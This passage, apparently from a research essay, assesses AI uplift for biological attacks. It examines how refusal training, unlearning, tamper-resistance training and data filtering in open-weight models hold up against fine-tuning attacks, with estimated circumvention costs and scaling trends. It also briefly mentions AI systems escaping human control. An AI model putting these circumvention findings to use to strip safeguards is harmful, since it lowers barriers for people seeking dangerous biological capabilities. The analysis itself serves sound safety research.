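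These were written exercises, and nobody appears to have run a laboratory trial with experts. METR explains that this would be harder than the novice trial because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the best trial covers the people who are furthest from being able to carry out an attack.

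The evidence on biological AI models comes from bacteriophages that researchers designed with Evo models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the team, from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, designed complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs infected and killed *E. coli*.

Phages are also much easier to test than a human virus would be. The researchers could add their phages to a dish of bacteria and quickly see which ones worked. A virus's ability to spread between people depends on much more than whether it can infect cells in a dish, and a group working in secret would have no comparable way to test that ability. The researchers also had the skill to turn a computer file into a living virus. Their result is strong evidence about the design step, but it provides almost no evidence about how many people could complete the other steps.

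AI agents may enlarge this group. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents and found that they could take the first steps in using biological design software. But starting a program is much easier than producing a useful design with it, and the paper recommends testing the agents' design abilities next.

Peppin and colleagues are sceptical about chatbots but recommend paying more attention to AI models built for biology. Whether a safeguard in such a model would stop a skilled group depends on which skills the group has. A team that can run Evo 2 and build viruses probably includes, or could hire, someone able to retrain the model on data its developers left out. A few good laboratory biologists with no computing experience might be unable to do this. A safeguard in the text model could also hinder them, because they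 would be relying on an agent to operate the biological model.

### A state programme

A state can already employ virologists, build secure laboratories and make its own DNA. AI might speed up its research or, as Moulange fears, help it build a weapon worse than any that exists. Since states already have the necessary skill, AI adds to the danger almost entirely by increasing the worst harm they could cause.

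No uplift trial covers secret government programmes, and it is hard to imagine one that could. A government would not publish how much AI had helped its programme, and volunteers in a university laboratory are a poor substitute for the programme's staff.

To get past an open-weight safeguard, a state could pay to undo it, train its own model, or add unpublished data from its own laboratories. The remaining barriers are mostly political. A government has to fear retaliation if others trace the attack, and a contagious disease could spread back across its border. Guerra's argument for early detection and attribution is strongest for state attackers because both make it harder for them to stay hidden. Vaccines and protective equipment would also help regardless of who released the pathogen, but mostly after people have started to fall ill.

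A funder who worries mainly about attacks by novices or small groups has more reason to pay for open-weight safeguards, but still has to ask how likely such attacks are.

### How much a small probability is worth

Past attacks are only a rough starting point. La Nación's *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, a Spanish version of a New York Times report, counts a few dozen biological attacks since 1970. All were relatively small. The best known, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people in the United States.

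This record may mean that very few people want to kill at random on a huge scale, in which case making it easier will change little. It could also mean that more people have wanted to but lacked the skill, in which case AI is much more dangerous. We can't tell from the record which is true, because people who gave up early don't appear in it.

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a rough estimate that takes the second possibility seriously. He compared a world where developers publish the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons with one where only closed, well-safeguarded models have this ability. He guessed that open release would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

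Multiplying an extra 0.1% annual chance by 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. This is an average over many possible years, of which nearly all would have no extra deaths and a few would have millions. Greenblatt's own headline figure is higher, at perhaps 100,000 a year. Pandemics of the same size would produce that figure if the added chance were about 0.33%.

The 0.1% is a guess, and Greenblatt says it depends heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent. Changing the guess tenfold in either direction changes the result by the same factor.

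| Added chance per year | Expected deaths per year, if a pandemic kills 30 million |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 300,000 |

For a funder, the cost of preventing a death differs a hundredfold between the top and bottom rows. Suppose that a $10 million project could remove 1% of the added risk for one year. On Greenblatt's figure, it would prevent 300 expected deaths at about $33,000 each. With the lower probability, the cost per death rises to about $330,000, and with the higher one it falls to about $3,300.

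The assumed size of the outbreak matters just as much. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished the core tasks. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, an increase four times as large as Greenblatt's 0.1 points. But their definition included accidents, and an outbreak could qualify with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The extra 0.4 points would mean 400 expected deaths a year if every additional outbreak killed 100,000 people, and 120,000 if every one killed 30 million.

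One of Greenblatt's readers objected that terrorists could already do great damage with few resources but rarely try. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of likely attackers reduces the risk, but said nobody can be confident the number is low enough to rule out a few slightly competent attempts. He added that an early, widely reported attack might inspire imitators, as mass shootings do. His reply is a reason to put the probability above zero, but not to choose 0.1% over 0.01%.

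The estimate also applies only to models that have reached the stated level of ability. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it when used by skilled people. Participants in Active Site's trial, who used o3 among other models, completed the core tasks no more often than people without AI. This suggests o3 had not reached that level for ordinary novices, so 30,000 deaths a year is probably too high for an open model of similar ability. No equivalent trial is available to correct the estimate for the models of late 2026.

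Greenblatt thinks the benefit of publishing such models probably outweighs the expected deaths, because open weights help outside researchers work on a problem that worries him more, AI systems escaping human control. He calls this judgment uncertain and doesn't advocate campaigning for or against release. He wants developers who publish such models to filter virology out of the training data and support better DNA screening. Both measures are aimed mainly at amateurs, since a state could supply its own data and make its own DNA.

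## How well do safeguards built into open-weight models work?

Developers can build safeguards into a model's weights in four main ways. Filtering virology out of the training data, as Greenblatt recommends, is the only one that acts before the model has learned the dangerous material. The other three, refusal training, unlearning and tamper-resistance training, are applied later to contain what the model already knows. Filtering has held up best in published tests, but those results come from small text models and have one serious gap.

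In most of these tests, researchers train a protected model further on material related to the blocked ability and measure how much of the ability returns. They usually count the extra training in steps. In each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. A batch might hold four examples or 128, so the same number of steps can mean very different amounts of training.

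Researchers often measure biological knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless itself. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A higher score after tampering shows that the model has regained related expertise, but not that it could help someone build a weapon.

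### Refusal training

Kim's description of refusal training as a thin behavioural layer fits the research. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning brings back abilities that earlier fine-tuning had hidden.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusals survive tampering in 21 open-weight models, including five with extra defences. It tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 trials per combination, and kept the most harmful result. It only counted results in which the model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen by 10% or less, because a badly damaged model may agree to anything but won't be much help to an attacker. Without this limit, one model's general score fell from 59% to 18%.

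Each answer to a harmful request received a score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, but in a smaller set of trials on larger models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 0.86 and one with 70 billion scored 0.93. Refusals do not seem any harder to remove from larger models.

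Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised the scores, though by less. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore weaken the refusals by accident.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to suppress the knowledge itself after training. In circuit breaking, one of the best known, the developer collects harmful and ordinary text, then trains the model so that its internal activity stays the same on the ordinary text but changes direction completely on the harmful text. This should disrupt the model's processing of the dangerous subject, so that it can't give a useful answer even if it doesn't refuse.

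Unlearning works well until somebody tampers with the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compared two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU, with their own method, TAR. They applied each to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and ran 26 fine-tuning attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default.

| Safeguard | Biosecurity score before tampering | Average biosecurity score after tampering | General knowledge score before tampering |
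|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

The unlearning methods LLMU and RMU lowered the biosecurity score almost to the level of random guessing and barely reduced general knowledge. But the average attack then restored 77% of the lost score for LLMU and 86% for RMU.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned a model on ordinary Wikipedia text. That text could hardly have taught the model the biology it had seemed to lack, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

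### Training a model to resist tampering

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, rehearses the attack in advance. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard and then repeats the following steps:

1. Simulate an attacker by fine-tuning the protected model for 64 steps.
2. Measure how much of the blocked ability has come back.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, while keeping the model's other abilities.

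Tamirisa and colleagues did this 750 times for each subject. In symbols, they looked for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × (average of L₁(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

L₁ is large when the simulated attacks succeed, and L₂ is large when the model loses ordinary ability. The two λs are the weights on these terms. For biology, the researchers gave L₁ a weight of 4 and L₂ a weight of 1.

The choice of L₁ mattered a great deal. The researchers got better results by rewarding the model for staying uncertain after an attack, with its predictions spread evenly over the possible next words, than by making the attacker's training error as large as possible. Maximizing the error disrupted only the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. With the reward for uncertainty, the model eventually stayed uncertain throughout the simulated attack.

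TAR kept the average biosecurity score after tampering to 35.2%, far below the scores with other methods. It also lowered the general knowledge score by 12.6 percentage points, and its protection varied across attacks unlike those used in training. The gain was much smaller when the researchers used TAR to protect refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

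Other researchers have had less success with TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. They also cite two outside studies that found it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. Hossain and colleagues tested a TAR model that its developers had published. Its worst score for harmful answers was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but its general knowledge score was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Most of the gap in general knowledge came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it helped slightly on one and had no effect on the other two.

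Their test measured compliance with harmful requests, so it doesn't contradict TAR's better result on knowledge questions. The loss of general ability may be the bigger obstacle, because few developers would accept a much worse model for partial protection.

### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, is the best evidence in favour of open-weight safeguards. A team from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and filtered different amounts of biology out of the training data.

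The filter has two stages. To build the first, the researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training data, skip the second stage and are kept. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples checks the remaining documents and rejects those that look dangerous. Running it took an estimated 0.83% of the computing used to train the model.

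The models in the experiment were trained on data screened with less precise versions of this filter. For the "strong" version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. For the "weak" version, they did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, which cut removals there to about 5%. The results therefore show what happens when a developer removes a lot of biology, much of it harmless, and provide less evidence about a filter that removes only the dangerous part.

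WMDP is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions. The researchers therefore removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, while the strongly and weakly filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%. In a harder format, where the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering barely changed the models' general knowledge.

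The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of related biology text for up to 10,000 steps. The models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores. An attacker who tampers with a filtered model has to teach it the subject, which takes much more training than uncovering knowledge it already has.

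#### Where filtering fails

Models trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in a document. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passages, but fine-tuning reversed this. None of the defences tested, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with supplied documents.

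O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this may not help an attacker much, because anyone who can find the right passage can read it without a model. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less reassuring for an AI agent that can search hundreds of papers, combine what it finds and help when an experiment goes wrong. A model that is ignorant of the subject might be worse at such searches, just as a novice is worse than an expert at finding answers online. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, know of no direct test of this in large models.

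*Deep Ignorance* also tried to confuse the models further by adding documents full of false biology to the training data. This didn't improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores. The paper suggests that even false biology text may have made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions.

Filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. Other groups have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove, whereas a willingness to be rude or to go along with a harmful request doesn't depend on particular facts. If they are right, biology is a good subject for filtering. A filtered model might still comply with an attacker's request, but its answers would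 contain less useful information.

#### The evidence from gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. The company reduced the amount of biology-related data in that model's training but not in the training of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, so it expected gpt-oss to be worse at biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. The paper concludes that filtering the data was not an easy way to limit the model's biology ability, and adds that training gpt-oss on more biology may not be a quick way for attackers to improve it either.

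On SecureBio's tests, the copies of gpt-oss that the team had deliberately made more dangerous did about as well on average as o3.

It is hard to say why filtering did so little here. Casper and colleagues point out that developers rarely publish how much they removed or how much computing they used to do it. *Deep Ignorance* removed about a twelfth of its documents, while OpenAI may have left in enough biology for the model to learn from. A larger model might also learn more from the same remaining material, or piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless documents. Casper and colleagues list both as open problems.

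The best result so far comes from a small research model that its developers describe as uncompetitive, and the worst comes from a model that people use. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored only 18 points above chance on the cleaned-up questions, so there was little knowledge for filtering to remove. I would put more weight on a repeat of the experiment with a larger model than on any further test of this one.

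### Why claims about tamper resistance conflict

Papers on unlearning and tamper-resistance training often report that a model withstood hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues wrote in a March 2026 survey that outside testers find even the best of these methods last for only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

Part of this gap comes from the units. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both sides in steps, which makes the gap look larger than it is. An attack of 500 steps with 128 examples in each batch uses 64,000 examples, so "tens of thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" can describe the same test. The choice of unit also affects how *Deep Ignorance* compares with earlier work. Its longest attack had 20 times as many steps as the longest in the TAR paper, but with only 16 examples in each batch, it used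 160,000 examples, 2.5 times the most that the TAR attacks could have used.

The rest of the gap is real, and much of it comes from the choice of attack. Hossain and colleagues first tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, which had at most 64 steps and used data that was only 2% harmful. On one model, Booster cut the score for harmful answers after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, so a paper that reported only this attack could honestly have called Booster a success. Under a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of Booster they tried.

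One successful attack proves that someone can remove a safeguard, but a failed attack may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach. Most tests cover only further training, not other ways of altering a model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that attacks they didn't try would probably recover more from their filtered models.

*TamperBench* doesn't show whether filtering holds for 10,000 steps, because it tested only safeguards based on refusal. It also isn't fully independent of the earlier work, since Stephen Casper co-led *Deep Ignorance*, led the survey and contributed to *TamperBench*. An attempt by an unconnected team to break the filtered models would be more informative. The models are public, so any team with modest computing resources could try.

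### Biological AI models

Filtering looks weaker in models trained on genetic sequences. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this worked in the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters. Its framework, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and how deadly a virus is.

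For the sequence test, they fine-tuned the model on a group of related viruses but left out one species. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one processor, the model predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. It did much worse when they left out a whole genus, the next level up in biological classification. In one virus family, 1,000 steps reduced the model's uncertainty about the missing genus by about 20%, but it was still more uncertain than it was about harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

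The researchers compared the model's ranking of mutated viral proteins with laboratory measurements. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, the original model scored 0.034. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps raised this to 0.164, close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses.

Evo 2 contained some of this information before any fine-tuning. When Wei and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activity, the mutation score reached 0.159. The same approach predicted how deadly influenza strains were in mice, with a correlation of up to 0.46. As a check, they repeated it with a Llama text model that had never trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2's best correlation for deadliness was 77% higher, which puts Llama's at about 0.26. Part of the signal therefore doesn't depend on biological training, but much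 of it apparently does.

These results count against the filter but provide little evidence about immediate danger. A mutation score of 0.16 is weak, and ESM 2, which the altered model matched, is also weak at this task. Scale AI, where much of the team did the work, calls the model's predictions far too unreliable for malicious use. The study covered one model, and its data on deadliness came only from influenza in mice. It also didn't test whether the altered model could design a working virus.

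Filtering may be less effective for genetic models than for text models, which need particular documents to learn a particular fact. Genetic models learn general patterns in DNA, many of which also occur in viruses that the developer left out of the training data. Closely related viruses have especially similar genomes, which would explain why the model recovered a missing species so much faster than a missing genus.

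Data filtered out of a biological model's training set is also easier to replace than data filtered out of a text model's. O'Brien and colleagues hope that attackers will struggle to assemble good training material for text models, because experts would have to collect and check it. For a biological model, Wei and colleagues used only public data, much of it from a government database of viral sequences. Filtering a biological model's training data therefore protects best when the relevant data is hard to get, which a developer can't control by changing the model.

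## How long can a safeguard hold as computing gets cheaper?

Researchers measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, but those steps cost attackers money. The 2026 essay therefore converts resistance into a circumvention cost, which is the cost of the computing needed to modify a safeguarded model until it recovers the blocked capability. The essay then examines how long that cost would remain more than an attacker could afford as computing gets cheaper.

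### The ceiling

However good a safeguard is, an attacker can train an equivalent model from scratch. The cost of that training limits how much protection the safeguard can provide, because nobody would pay more than that to undo it. The real limit is probably lower, since fine-tuning only has to restore the part the developer removed, while training from scratch has to teach the model everything.

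The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says tamper-resistant methods should make removing a safeguard take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. Present methods are far from this. For example, the longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models took only about 0.06% of the computing used to train them.

Training a model to a given level of performance also gets cheaper each year. A dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated this second gain at roughly threefold a year. Together, the two gains cut the cost of training by a factor of about 4.2 each year.

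If a cost of C dollars falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches an attacker's budget of B dollars after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r) years.

The essay applies these rates to Evo 2, a genome model that cost an estimated $10 million to train. It estimates that if the cost fell by a factor of 4.2 each year, it would drop below $100,000 in about four years and below $10,000 in about six. The formula gives 3.2 and 4.8 years, so the essay slightly overstates how long a safeguard would hold. With hardware progress alone, the cost would stay above $100,000 for almost 14 years.

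### Keeping out a $10,000 attacker for three years

Because the ceiling on the cost of circumvention keeps falling, the essay treats safeguards as a way to gain time for other defences. It supposes that three years would be enough and that the attacker can spend $10,000 on computing. For the circumvention cost to stay above that budget for three years, it has to be at least $10,000 × r³ today, where r is the factor by which it falls each year.

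| Assumed progress | Yearly fall in cost | Circumvention cost needed today | Evo 2 training cost falls below $10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.4 times | $27,000 | 20.5 years |
| Hardware, and algorithms at 3 times a year | 4.2 times | $740,000 | 4.8 years |
| Hardware, and algorithms at 6 times a year | 8.4 times | $5.9 million | 3.2 years |

The last row uses a newer Epoch estimate, from December 2025, which put algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The bottom of the range means no algorithmic progress, so the safeguard would have to cost $27,000 to undo today, as in the first row. At the top, it would have to cost $3.4 billion. This range is too wide for a precise forecast, and the choice of rate affects the answer more than anything else in the calculation.

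The formula also shows how much longer a better safeguard lasts. Making a safeguard ten times as costly to undo adds 6.8 years of protection if only hardware improves, 1.6 years at the essay's combined rate, and 1.1 years at the newer one. Delay shortens the protection. Suppose researchers took two years to develop a perfect safeguard for a model like Evo 2. If training costs fell by a factor of 4.2 each year, training an equivalent model would by then cost about $570,000, and the safeguard would keep out an attacker with $10,000 for another 2.8 years.

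The essay applies the same rate to the ceiling and to the safeguard, which probably underestimates how long the safeguard will hold. Much algorithmic progress comes from better model designs and training data. These help someone training a new model, but help much less when someone fine-tunes an old one, whose design and original training are already fixed. Better fine-tuning methods would help in that case, but Epoch's estimate doesn't show how quickly those methods improve.

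If so, two separate conditions have to hold. At the essay's combined rate, training an equivalent model has to cost at least $740,000 today, a condition Evo 2 easily meets. The minimum cost of undoing the safeguard has to be between $27,000 and $740,000, depending on how fast fine-tuning improves. The lower figure is the fairer test of whether a safeguard is hopeless, because it assumes fine-tuning doesn't improve at all.

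### What it costs to undo data filtering

The essay puts the cost of the longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models at about $200. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about $50. *Deep Ignorance* reports that four fine-tuning runs took roughly 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker would need only one run. All four would cost about $170 at the same hourly price, which may explain the essay's higher figure.

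A rough check supports the lower number. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on the attack's 305 million tokens required about 12.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations). Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions about hardware imply a price of about $3.30 per exaFLOP, or $42 for the attack. Casper and colleagues likewise write that attacks lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

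These figures leave out the attacker's time and the work of collecting suitable text. Full recovery could also cost more, because the filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end of the attack. Even so, the essay's $200 figure would have to rise about 140-fold to reach $27,000.

At the same price per operation, training the *Deep Ignorance* model from scratch would cost about $75,000. A perfect safeguard on a model of that size would therefore hold for six years against an attacker with $10,000 if only hardware improved, and for only 1.4 years at the combined rate. For small models, the ceiling is a problem even if researchers solve tamper resistance completely.

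### How quickly the cost must grow with model size

Larger models cost more to train and to fine-tune, so the same safeguard might be a much bigger obstacle on a larger model. The essay assumes that circumvention cost follows a power law:

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)ᵏ

C₀ is the known cost of undoing the safeguard on a model with N₀ parameters, and C is the cost on a model with N parameters. The exponent k describes how fast the cost grows with model size. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to attack if k = 1, and a hundred times as much if k = 2.

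One reason to expect the exponent k to be near 1 is that the computing needed to process a token is proportional to the number of parameters. If large and small models need the same number of tokens to recover, the total computing grows in the same proportion. k is above 1 if larger models need more tokens and below 1 if they need fewer.

The table gives the k needed to keep out a $10,000 attacker for three years, starting from a model with 7 billion parameters. The first row adds Maiwald and colleagues' lower estimate to the essay's three starting costs.

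| Cost at 7 billion parameters | 70 billion, hardware only | 70 billion, combined rate | 700 billion, hardware only | 700 billion, combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

At 70 billion parameters, somewhat larger than Evo 2, today's best safeguard would need its cost to grow faster than the square of model size. At 700 billion, growth slightly faster than proportional might be enough if only hardware improves. The argument therefore depends on the growth exponent, k, but according to the essay, there appeared to be no published measurements of how tamper resistance scales for any kind of safeguard.

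### The first measurements

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They couldn't afford models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge of biology. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing individual tokens, which lets a developer delete a medical phrase and keep the rest of the page.

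Filtering removed more knowledge from larger models. The largest token-filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

Those numbers show how little the models learned initially but are a poor guide to how hard it is to teach them afterwards. Rathi and Radford tested that separately by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model protected by RMU, the unlearning method. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many.

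They also found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computing to recover. This sounds like bad news for safeguards, but the share can shrink while the cost rises. Call the pretraining computing P, and suppose the share needed for recovery falls as P⁻ᵃ. The computing needed for recovery then grows as P¹⁻ᵃ. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more training data, so P grew with the square of model size. Substituting N² for P gives

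k = 2(1 − a).

The cost of an attack therefore grows faster than model size if a is below 0.5, and more slowly if a is above 0.5. Rathi and Radford report the direction of the trend but not the value of a.

Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) used the same medical proxy and published the token counts needed for the calculation. They also tested a new method. While training a model on filtered data, they took one step in the opposite direction every 50 steps, making the model slightly worse at predicting medical documents. The exponents below come from fitting a power law to their results at four model sizes.

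| Safeguard | Tokens to recover, 113 million parameters | Tokens to recover, 1.03 billion parameters | a | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 | 0.43 | 1.1 |
| DETER | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 0.08 | 1.8 |

With document filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*, growth is slightly less than proportional to model size. DETER does far better, with growth close to the square of model size. Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression and heavier token filtering for their largest model, which could distort the trend, but excluding that model changes the last two exponents only to 1.1 and 1.9.

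At about $3.30 per exaFLOP, however, undoing DETER on the largest model would cost only around four cents, and undoing document filtering a fraction of a cent. A high k helps little when the starting cost is so low. If DETER's trend continued, the cost would reach roughly $100 at 70 billion parameters and $7,000 at 700 billion.

The two studies also differ on how much token filtering helps. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token filtering took almost nine times as many tokens as undoing document filtering, while in Glarou and Jaggi's it took about twice as many. The models differed in size, and the teams used different filtering thresholds and fine-tuning schedules. Any value of k taken from a single study should be treated as similarly uncertain.

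#### Protein models

Maiwald and colleagues provide the best evidence on biological models. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins and their close relatives out of the training data, and then fine-tuned the models on the removed families. Maiwald mentored the essay's author, who had mentioned that a group was working on this question, so the two works aren't fully independent.

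Restoring a model's ability to predict viral proteins took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 ($47 to $79) for the largest model. Over the whole range, the compute required grew as parameter count to the power k, with k about 1.3. The exponent was about 1.7 between the first two sizes and about 0.9 between the last two. The team checked the largest model at only four points during fine-tuning, so this slowdown may not be real.

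Maiwald and colleagues note that the share of pretraining data needed for recovery rose with model size, contrary to Rathi and Radford's finding. Much of this conflict may come from how the two teams trained their models. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, so the share rises whenever k is above 1. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, so the share falls whenever k is below 2. An exponent k of 1.3 would produce both results.

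#### Applying the exponents

Starting from $50 to $200 at 7 billion parameters, the two exponents for filtering give the following costs.

| Exponent | Cost at 70 billion parameters | Cost at 700 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (document filtering, text models) | $400 to $1,600 | $3,000 to $13,000 |
| 1.3 (filtering, protein models) | $1,000 to $4,000 | $20,000 to $80,000 |

Only the bottom right cell includes the $27,000 needed if only hardware improves, and no cell comes near $740,000. The essay's pessimism therefore looks right for models of about Evo 2's size. It is less well supported for the largest models, because the more favourable exponent would be enough at the slower rate of progress. However, that exponent comes from protein models, and the largest models are text models.

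### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

These estimates extend trends from models with at most 3 billion parameters to models more than 200 times as large. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 5 billion parameters and included virology among the subjects they removed. Like Rathi and Radford, they found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. But they attacked every model with the same small sample of about 500,000 tokens and didn't measure how much full recovery would take, so we can't estimate k from their results.

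There is a mathematical reason to think that small models understate k. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) studies how the effort needed to make a model safe grows with its size. He proves that if the total effort is a sum of several power laws, the fastest-growing one gradually dominates, so a trend fitted to small models underestimates the exponent for large ones. The same would hold for an attacker who had to complete several tasks, each requiring its own amount of effort.

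But an attacker who can choose between methods will pick the cheapest, and this has the opposite effect. As models grow, the method whose cost rises most slowly eventually becomes the cheapest, so estimates of k from small models are too high. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, ordinary fine-tuning on the removed data, and think cheaper ones may exist. It is unknown which of the two effects is stronger.

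The trend may also break for very capable models. Rathi and Radford warn of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering works better as models grow, then worse past some size, because a large enough model might learn from the few dangerous examples that slip through. They recommend extending the measurements beyond 7 billion parameters. A study at 30 or 70 billion would be much more expensive but would directly test the essay's central assumption.

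### Whether the proxies are a guide to danger

Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their training data to filter out medicine, which is a huge subject. The knowledge that matters for a biological weapon is much narrower, so an attacker might need fewer examples to restore it to a filtered model, or might struggle to find good examples at all. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining the data is a meaningful obstacle. For protein models and Evo 2, most of the relevant data is public.

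The protein study suggests that performance on the most worrying material may take less compute than average to restore. For a model with 650 million parameters, recovering performance on a group of dangerous pathogens took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, less than half of what the slowest group to recover needed. Performance on influenza A and on other viruses that infect humans had recovered by the first check, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs, or about $2.

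A model can match an unfiltered model's predictions without regaining all its abilities. Glarou and Jaggi kept fine-tuning their two largest DETER models well past the point where they matched unfiltered models on medical papers. The models still did worse on medical questions than models protected by document filtering alone and given the same fine-tuning. A cost estimate based on matching predictions may therefore understate what an attacker would pay for useful answers, though for these small models even the longer attack would have cost less than a dollar.

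None of these studies measures the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues say that no existing test can translate their scores into biological risk.

### Attackers with more than $10,000

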